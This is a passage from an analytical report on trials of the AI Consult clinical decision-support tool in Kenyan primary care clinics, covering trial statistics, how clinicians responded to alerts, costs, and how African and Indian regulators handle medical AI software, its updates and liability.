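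A bigger problem is that the doctors rated the notes rather than the consultations themselves. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician who has always asked about allergies starts writing down the answer, the doctors would count one fewer error, even though the patient received the same care. This is most likely to happen in history-taking, which showed the largest improvement. Better record-keeping is less likely to explain a change of drug.

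OpenAI funded the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blind rating limited how much these interests could affect the results, and the paper also includes a less favourable finding. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had used the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients.

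### Two opposite results from one trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large test of whether AI Consult helps patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the automatic version. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, whom they phoned three and 14 days after their visits. They counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. The doctors who classified these events did not know which clinicians had the tool.

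The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the study. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

Failures were slightly more common with the tool, but the researchers report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. The odds of failure are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one. An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds with the tool. Without adjustment, the ratio is:

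(102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08

The adjustment takes account of the clinic and the clinician. It matters because the researchers assigned clinicians to the two groups, not patients, and some clinicians saw many more patients than others. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, an uneven split like this can reverse the overall result, as these invented figures show:

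| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 15 failures in 400 (3.8%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 failures in 400 (1.0%) | 13 failures in 1,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 34 failures in 1,400 (2.4%) | 28 failures in 1,400 (2.0%) |

Failure is less common with the tool in each clinic but more common with it overall, because most patients seen with the tool attended the clinic that treats sicker people. This is Simpson's paradox. Something similar presumably happened in the trial, and differences between clinicians may have contributed.

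The adjusted result is the fairer comparison, but it does not show that the tool works, because its interval includes 1 and it rests on only 196 failures. In absolute terms, the researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 estimates are not independent evidence.

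NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure was the reduction in the adjusted odds of failure. The researchers counted eight more failures with the tool than without it, but a reader of NPR's report could easily conclude that they had counted fewer.

The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, a very large effect for on-screen advice. On similar assumptions, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take at least 30,000 patients. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

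### Why better notes need not mean healthier patients

In the trial, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed notes from 2,000 visits. They gave better ratings for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness to notes by clinicians who had AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high on each of the three measures.

Such an improvement may barely affect treatment failure, because most primary care patients recover anyway. Suppose AI Consult prevents a treatment error in 72 of every 1,000 visits, as the 2025 study suggests, and one in 50 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within 14 days. The tool would then prevent about 1.4 failures per 1,000 visits, reducing the rate from 2.0% to just under 1.9%. That reduction would be worthwhile at a low price, but this trial could not have detected it. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes a similar argument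 in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Fourteen days is also too short to show some benefits, such as preventing a stroke by treating high blood pressure. But the trial measured some of the clinicians' decisions directly, and these hardly changed:

| Decision | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
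| Antibiotic for a patient with a fever | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) |
| Eligible child referred to a nutritionist | 44 of 130 (34%) | 35 of 120 (29%) |

All of these differences could be due to chance, and some of the groups were small. Still, if the tool had greatly improved clinicians' decisions, these results would probably show some sign of it. Part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than in the care, because the software let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into their notes. A note could therefore describe a better plan than the one the patient received.

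Treatment failure is also an imperfect measure of bad care. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate drugs sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were responding to whether they got the drugs they felt they needed. A patient with a cold who does not get an antibiotic may return a week later still coughing, and the trial could count that as a failure. If AI Consult persuaded clinicians to withhold unnecessary drugs, it could increase the measured failure rate.

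Clinicians in the two groups also worked in the same buildings and could pick up habits from each other, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas Penda's managers had pushed clinicians to respond to alerts during the 2025 study.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

The family physicians in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged that clinicians' responses were not justified in 71.6% of cases. On its own, this figure could suggest that clinicians were obeying bad advice. The trial's flow diagram shows that they were mostly failing to follow advice that the panel thought was good:

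| Clinician's response | Alerts | Panel thought it justified | Panel thought it unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

In 701 of the 716 unjustified responses, the clinician had followed the advice only partly or not at all. The diagram also shows how clinicians responded to advice of different quality:

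| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Clinicians could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, rejecting 40% of the advice in the bottom row and 22% of the advice that the panel rated as definitely or mostly safe. But they were about as likely to fully follow bad advice (21%) as good advice (20%). These percentages are rough because the bottom row has only 42 alerts.

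In the trial, clinicians fully or partly followed 60% of the bad advice and 78% of the good advice. In the earlier safety study of the first version, clinicians acted on 58% of harmful recommendations and 22% of beneficial ones. The two studies defined good advice and acceptance differently, and clinicians had to acknowledge the trial's red alerts. Still, the contrast is a reason not to conclude from the earlier study that clinicians prefer harmful advice.

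The panel may have been too harsh on clinicians who followed only part of the advice. An alert can contain several suggestions, and the panel rated 424 pieces of advice as only mostly safe and appropriate. In some of these cases, leaving out the doubtful part would have been right, yet the panel approved of only 86 of the 573 partial responses. Clinicians may also have had reasons they did not write down, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

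The panel's verdicts may partly reflect whether it agreed with the model. The panel approved of 180 decisions to follow advice fully, and it had rated the same number of fully followed alerts as definitely or mostly safe. It could therefore have judged a clinician's rejection of good advice unjustified even when the clinician had a local reason for it.

If the panel was broadly right, Penda's patients lost more from good advice that clinicians ignored than from bad advice that they accepted. The Pakistani trials of faulty advice could not show this, because the researchers set how often the advice was wrong. In Penda's clinics, the advice was seldom wrong but often not useful enough to change what a busy clinician did. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, and that she finds about half of the recommendations helpful. She said the others are seldom wrong but help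 less.

Red alerts cannot show what the model missed. In the 2025 study, the doctors found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits where the final treatment check was red, but also in 33.6% of those where it was green. The colours were therefore informative, but a green tick did not mean the treatment was right. A clinician who reads it as approval may stop looking for problems, which is the error of omission that Price described.

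### What it costs

In the trial, the model cost about four cents per patient, which would come to $16,000 a year for all of Penda's visits. A single long answer from the first version cost half a cent, but the automatic version checks the notes several times during each visit.

Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents), which would more than pay for the model. But the researchers decided to look at drug spending only after seeing the main results, so this finding needs confirmation. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often in both groups, so they may have saved money by choosing cheaper ones.

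The four cents do not include the electronic records, computers, internet connection, engineers or coaching. Other organisations testing Penda's system would pay $700 for setup and up to $500 a month for hosting. The largest cost could be clinicians' time. In the 2025 study, they typically spent 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. If every visit took 3.4 minutes longer, Penda would need about 23,000 more hours of clinicians' work a year. In the later trial, however, the typical visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

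### Whether clinicians lose their skills

Agweyu and colleagues warn in their trial report that sustained reliance on the tool could erode clinicians' skills. But the only relevant figures from Penda suggest that clinicians improved. At the start of the 2025 study, the model's first check of at least one part of the notes triggered a red alert in 45% of visits in the tool group. By the end, the share had fallen to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% among clinicians who never saw the alerts. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

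The measurement came from the model itself, so the clinicians may have learned medicine or just how to write notes that satisfy the model. The study also lasted only 11 weeks, which may be too short for a loss of skill to appear. Penda could test whether clinicians rely on the tool by hiding the alerts from some experienced users for a few months while the software kept checking their notes. If their notes triggered more red alerts, they would have been relying on it. Independent doctors would also have to rate the notes to check that the model's judgments reflect the quality of care.

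### Beyond Penda's clinics

None of these studies tested AI Consult outside Penda, whose clinics are better equipped than most in Kenya. The clinics have on-site laboratories and pharmacies, regular training and audits, and electronic records that the model can read. In 2019 and 2020, Penda also introduced rule-based reminders and other improvements, after which its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. The reminders covered only some common conditions, so Penda also wanted a language model.

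A poorer clinic might gain more from the tool because its clinicians make more mistakes that the model could catch, or less because it could not do the tests or supply the drugs that the model recommends. A clinic with paper records could not use the tool. Even at Penda, unreliable internet connections delayed answers, and managers had to persuade some clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because the advice came too late if they wrote them afterwards.

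Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital, criticised the early enthusiasm before the trial's results appeared. His opinion article, *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026), warned against "premature celebration" and pointed out that two studies of the tool had produced different results. His caution was reasonable, but the studies published by then examined different versions of the tool and addressed different questions, so their differences do not necessarily mean that one was wrong. After the trial, Okumu told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm and that oversight has to continue.

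Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the results "reassuring but also sobering" and told NPR that he was working to introduce the tool in other countries. The trial offers only limited reassurance about safety. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But the interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial could not rule out that the tool nearly doubles the odds of such an event or cuts them by more than half. The researchers write that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harm and that their results are not evidence of equal safety.

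## Who must validate a tool and who answers for its errors

Penda Health could study AI Consult because OpenAI and the Gates Foundation paid for research. Most clinics have no such funders, so they depend on what regulators require developers to prove and disclose. Regulators in India and South Africa treat decision-support software as a medical device and expect foreign developers to address whether it works on local patients. Their rules cover notifying the regulator of software changes in much more detail than notifying the clinic.

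### What WHO recommends

WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) covers large multi-modal models, which can take in text, images and other kinds of data. WHO wrote it to help governments develop policies. It contains more than 40 recommendations, according to MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*. WHO offers them "for consideration", so they do not legally bind governments or companies.

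WHO wants developers to involve health workers and patients early and to build models for well-defined tasks. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, WHO wants governments to offer public computing power and datasets to developers who accept ethical conditions. It also recommends that a regulator assess health applications, as far as resources allow, and that independent auditors examine models after release and publish the results. Health providers should avoid using a model where its training data make it unsuitable and warn users of known risks.

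Published audits would give a small clinic evidence it could not produce itself. But WHO recommends them for models in large-scale use, so they would come too late for the first clinics that adopt a model. The allowance for limited resources is realistic, but it also excuses the countries whose clinicians are least able to check a tool's advice. WHO also leaves local decisions to users in tuberculosis screening, where each programme chooses its own threshold.

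### Rules in four countries

The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) names clinical decision support as an example of an AI medical device in its *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). SAHPRA says every such device needs authorisation, but it has not started registering individual products. For now, it licenses companies, which must list the devices they make or import.

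A South African clinic can't treat a company's licence as proof that anyone has checked its software. allAfrica's *Medical Devices Aren't Regulated in SA, but That Is Set to Change* reports that over 2,500 companies hold licences and more than 200,000 different devices are in use, but the national regulator, SAHPRA, does not yet assess most of these devices. SAHPRA planned to try out registration on 32 devices for HIV and tuberculosis, including X-ray devices for tuberculosis screening.

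For devices in its two higher risk classes, SAHPRA also wants proof of approval in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Europe, Japan or the United States, or by WHO. This saves a small regulator from repeating work, but it could also favour software built for rich markets, because a developer who designs a tool for African clinics has little other reason to seek approval in Europe. In the registration trial, a locally accredited body can assess devices that have no recognised foreign approval, which would reduce this problem.

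India has regulated software as a medical device since 2020, according to MedTech Spectrum's *India Regulatory Reference* (2026), and released its final guidance on 21 July 2026. The *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026), from the national drug and device regulator, CDSCO, explains the legally binding Medical Devices Rules of 2017 and states that it adds no new controls. Conventus Law notes that a patient records system may also fall under the rules if it supports clinical decisions or recommends treatment. A tool like AI Consult, which works inside the patient's record, could therefore count as a device.

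India ranks devices from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). For software that runs on its own, the class depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software affects the decision:

| Condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software guides the next step | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | D | C | B |
| Serious | C | B | A |
| Not serious | B | A | A |

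For less urgent conditions, CDSCO reasons partly that the user has a chance to detect a wrong recommendation. In a clinic with no laboratory or specialist, extra time may not help the user do so. CDSCO may put software in a higher class if people without clinical training use it in serious cases without specialist support. But it counts nurses as health professionals, so use by a nurse working alone would not trigger this rule, even if she has nothing to check the advice against.

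Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board regulates medical devices, which it defines to include software, according to RegDesk's *Kenya Medical Device Regulations*. Reports disagree about whether its newer rules are final. The Star (2026) reported in April that the board had published a guideline requiring makers to prove that medical software is safe and accurate before selling it. Ouma's *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (2026) described it as draft guidance the same month. In May, Ngugi's *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (2026) reported that the board was still drafting rules for AI, with the strictest requirements for tools that help to diagnose or guide treatment. The board may be working on two sets of rules, and a company should ask it which ones apply.

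*Kenya to rely on FDA for medical products approval* (Muchangi, 2025) describes an agreement under which Kenya should accept some US Food and Drug Administration decisions, including those on diagnostics, by December 2026. If Kenya applied this to decision-support software, a tool could enter the country on evidence from American patients alone, which is how Price expected contextual bias to spread.

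Rwanda's regulator, the Rwanda FDA, has written *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025). The title shows that the agency intends to approve such software, but the document still has placeholder letters in place of a reference number, so its legal status is unclear.

| Country | In force | Guidance or draft |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Company licence with a list of devices | AI requirements, September 2025 |
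| India | Licence for most devices, registration for many in the lowest class | Software guidance, July 2026 |
| Kenya | Device regulation by the Pharmacy and Poisons Board | Software guideline, April 2026, reported both as published and as a draft |
| Rwanda | A 2018 law giving Rwanda FDA authority over medical products | Software guidelines, 2025, status unclear |

Rich countries are also still phasing in their rules. The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

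### Local evidence and disclosure

Neither South Africa nor India requires a local trial for every tool. SAHPRA asks whether software trained abroad performs equally well on South African patients. A company with gaps in its data must justify them and reduce the risk, for instance by adding a warning to the label or collecting data after launch.

India requires developers to justify using a model trained or validated abroad, and allows them to add Indian evidence. Some new kinds of device need a clinical investigation in India, which the regulator, CDSCO, can waive only if there is no evidence, or even theoretical possibility, that the software will behave differently in Indian patients. The English COVID-19 model would have failed such a test in Vietnam. Google's retinal software would have been more likely to pass, at least for grading readable photographs.

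Evidence from one Indian hospital may not apply to another. CDSCO therefore asks developers to evaluate software in settings like those where people will use it, and to account for language, staff training and poor infrastructure. In Thailand, such a test could have revealed the rejected photographs and slow connections before the software reached ordinary clinics.

Indian applicants must also disclose where their data came from, which groups of patients the data cover, and whether any of the data are synthetic. Under this rule, a regulator would have learned that the access-to-care scores in the Bangladeshi maternal-risk model were synthetic. But the company gives this information to the regulator, while the clinic mainly gets the label and instructions. CDSCO could make the disclosure much more useful by publishing a summary.

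SAHPRA wants developers to tell users about a tool's purpose, limits and uncertainty. If developers can't explain how a complex model reaches its output, SAHPRA says they should focus on reporting its sensitivity, specificity and error rates. The experiments with wrong advice support this priority.

SAHPRA does not regard a general-purpose language model as a medical device unless somebody adapts it to a medical purpose, for example with a prompt. By this reasoning, AI Consult would be a medical device in South Africa, although GPT-4o on its own would not, and the duties would fall on whoever made or imported AI Consult.

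That company would struggle to meet the requirements because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, its developer usually keeps the training data secret, and nobody can test every question a clinician might ask. SAHPRA has not yet seen evidence that any supplier has produced the required documentation for a language model bought from another company. It tells companies in this position to ask whether the best available information is enough. This sensibly avoids an outright ban, but a clinic would need to know what evidence SAHPRA had agreed to do without.

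### An update the clinic did not hear about

Suppose a clinic buys chest X-ray software from a foreign company, tests it on local patients and chooses a threshold that sends 30% of them for a sputum test. The company later replaces the model on its own servers without telling anyone. The new model gives slightly lower scores, so the same threshold now sends only 20% for a test.

In South Africa, the company should notify SAHPRA before making a significant change, especially one to the algorithm's core logic. SAHPRA advises companies to lock the version they had when licensed, and says that major updates will probably need its review. If the company corrects a fault in devices already in use, the licence holder may have to file a separate report under SAHPRA's *Contact Details for Guideline No. SAHPGL-MD-03 Medical Device vigilance* (2026).

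In India, the licence holder needs approval for a major change, such as a new version that affects safety or effectiveness, and must notify the regulator of a minor one, such as "performance re-tuning within validated ranges". For foreign software, the licence holder is the importer, who can report an update only if the company tells them about it. The company might honestly class its new model as re-tuning because average accuracy in its own tests had not changed. The clinic's threshold would still be wrong, so an update that complied with Indian rules could undo a local validation.

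| | South Africa | India |
|---|---|---|
| Who tells the regulator | Company or importer, before a significant change | Licence holder, for approval of a major change or notice of a minor one |
| Who tells the clinic | No specific duty in the AI requirements | Company, if it has a change protocol that covers this |
| Who tests the new version | Company | Company |
| Who pays for the clinic's own retest | Not stated | Not stated |

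The change protocol in the table is a plan for handling updates. CDSCO encourages developers to write one where relevant, and it can include how the company will inform users and restore the old version if something goes wrong. In Kenya and Rwanda, where the status of the new guidelines is uncertain, a clinic's best protection is its contract.

The clinic could notice the change by counting referrals. If it screens 100 people a week and normally refers 30% of them, the number referred would vary by chance between about 21 and 39 in most weeks. A week with 20 referrals should prompt a call to the company, and a second such week would be unlikely to be due to chance. This check costs almost nothing, but it would miss an update that leaves the number of referrals unchanged while causing the wrong people to be referred.

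The clinic could then run the new version on stored X-rays from patients with known results, which is also cheap. Measuring sensitivity again on current patients would cost much more. If 5% of them have tuberculosis, the clinic would need 2,800 sputum tests, which would cost $28,000 at an assumed $10 each. Every other clinic using the software would face a similar bill.

The company should pay at least part of this cost, because it decides when to update and can spread the expense across its customers. It would probably raise its price, but it would also have a reason to update less often and test more carefully. A clinic can ask for this payment in the contract, along with advance notice of updates, a version number on the screen and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one. A health ministry buying for hundreds of clinics has a much better chance of getting these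 terms.

Some regulators want to make updates easier. Under a predetermined change control plan, a company describes future changes and how it will test them, and the regulator approves the plan along with the product. The company can then make those changes without a new application. The United States already uses such plans, and SAHPRA is waiting for international guidance on them. MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* supports them, although British law does not yet formally include them. A plan could let a developer correct a tool for local patients sooner, but it would also let more updates reach clinics without a fresh review, so it should require the developer to notify users.

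### When a patient is harmed

Suppose the updated software gives a low score to a man with tuberculosis, the clinician sends him home, and he becomes seriously ill. Who should compensate him depends on the country's general law on negligence and defective products, as neither SAHPRA's requirements nor CDSCO's guidance settles the question. The regulators can act against the company, and SAHPRA can suspend or revoke its authorisation.

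In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether the clinician acted as a competent colleague would have in the same position. She followed software her clinic had tested, and she did not know it had changed, so she would have a reasonable defence. Her defence would be weaker if the man had obvious symptoms and she relied on the score anyway. His case against the company would depend partly on showing that the old version would have flagged him, which he could do only if someone had kept that version.

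Rejecting the advice also carries a risk for the clinician. If the software had flagged the man and she had sent him home, the record would show that she had overruled a correct warning, whereas when she rejects wrong advice, the patient is usually fine and nobody examines her decision. So a clinician who worries about being sued may follow advice she doubts, as the cardiologist in Jordan feared. A hospital can reduce this pressure by recording her reasons and supporting her if they were sensible at the time.

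CDSCO tells developers to state how far responsibility for clinical decisions stays with health professionals. Such a statement is useful if it makes clear that a score is not a diagnosis. But a company could use it to pass the blame for its errors to a nurse who had no means of detecting them. A court or regulator should ask what the nurse could realistically have checked.

Price and Cohen propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries involving AI, because hospitals can adapt and monitor it. If a developer withholds the information a hospital needs to do so, liability should move to the developer. In the tuberculosis example, the company would be responsible because it kept the update secret.

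The proposal suits a large hospital better than a village clinic. A clinic with no engineer may be unable to use the information even if it receives all of it, and it may not have the money to compensate anyone. A foreign developer may have no assets in the country. Requiring a local importer to accept responsibility and carry insurance would give patients someone to sue, but it would raise the tool's price and might discourage companies from entering small markets.

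### The cost of waiting

Delaying a tool until there is local evidence can lead to deaths where wrong diagnoses and treatments are common, as in WHO's African region. A tool that is right more often than the clinicians could prevent many errors during the year a trial takes.

The argument for testing first is that nobody yet knows whether the tool will improve care in these clinics. A ministry may also find it hard to withdraw software after paying for it and training staff to use it. If every clinic starts at the same time, there is no comparison group, so harm could go unnoticed for years.

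The better choice depends on how likely the tool is to work locally. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 clinics each receive 2,500 visits a year. If the tool works, it prevents five serious errors per 1,000 visits, and if it doesn't, it causes five. A year of testing shows which is true, and the ministry then keeps or drops the tool. The expected numbers of errors prevented over five years are:

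| Plan | 70% chance that the tool works | 95% chance that the tool works |
|---|---|---|
| Start everywhere and never measure | 25,000 | 56,250 |
| Test for a year, then start if it works | 35,000 | 47,500 |
| Start in a random half, compare for a year, then expand or stop | 37,500 | 53,125 |

In this example, starting everywhere is the best plan only if the tool has more than a 90% chance of working. Below that, starting in a random half is better, and it beats waiting as long as the tool is more likely to help than to harm. The ministry can make an early start safer by first running the tool silently for a few weeks, recording its advice without showing it to clinicians. Independent doctors could then check its advice for dangerous errors before any patient is exposed to them.

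The numbers would change if a failed tool did much more harm than a good one prevented, or if a tool had already worked in similar clinics nearby. A ministry can reasonably ask for less new evidence when a tool has worked nearby, but it should ask for more when a drug-dosing tool has never been used in the country.

### Horizon 1000

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI now face this choice on a large scale. In January 2026 they announced a programme to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) puts the commitment at $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, an average of at most $50,000 per clinic. HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) reports that the programme will later expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria.

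OpenAI will supply technology and expertise, and the Gates Foundation will oversee the work with African governments, according to Zawya's *Gates, OpenAI to drive AI adoption by health clinics* (2026). The tools will help with triage, referrals, follow-up and paperwork, and give information in line with national guidelines. In South Africa, software that helps decide who needs a referral would probably count as a medical device, whereas software that only books appointments would not.

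The partners stress the need for speed. OpenAI says that sub-Saharan Africa is short of about 5.6 million health workers, and Fortune (2026) reports that Bill Gates sees AI as a "game changer" for access to good care. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, notes that the announcement came about a year after the United States shut down its aid agency, USAID.

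In its announcement, OpenAI promises to learn openly and to measure success by what meaningfully improves care, but it does not specify which outcomes the partners will measure, who will measure them or what result would make them stop. The safety study of AI Consult showed that measuring agreement with national guidelines would not be enough.

The programme could produce better evidence than any trial so far. The partners can't equip all 1,000 clinics at once, so they could draw lots to decide which clinics start first and compare them with those still waiting. At 2,500 visits per clinic a year, the programme would cover 2.5 million visits annually, far more than the Kenyan researchers thought necessary to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. Drawing lots would also avoid the doubt about sicker patients that weakened the Rwandan study of ePOCT+.

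Someone other than OpenAI should run the comparison and publish the results. Before the tools reach patients, the Rwanda Biomedical Centre could also test them on the health workers' questions it holds. Grading the answers is cheap enough for the partners to repeat the test whenever OpenAI changes the model.

By July 2026 the programme had become one of the foundation's main projects in Rwanda, and Gates had travelled there to look at the country's progress in health and AI (allAfrica, *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?*, 2026). *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the foundation has since committed to spending at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Bishop that efficiency gains from AI can't replace the billions that governments have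 cut from global health. A clinic that has lost tests or drugs because of those cuts will find it harder to check the software's advice or act on it.
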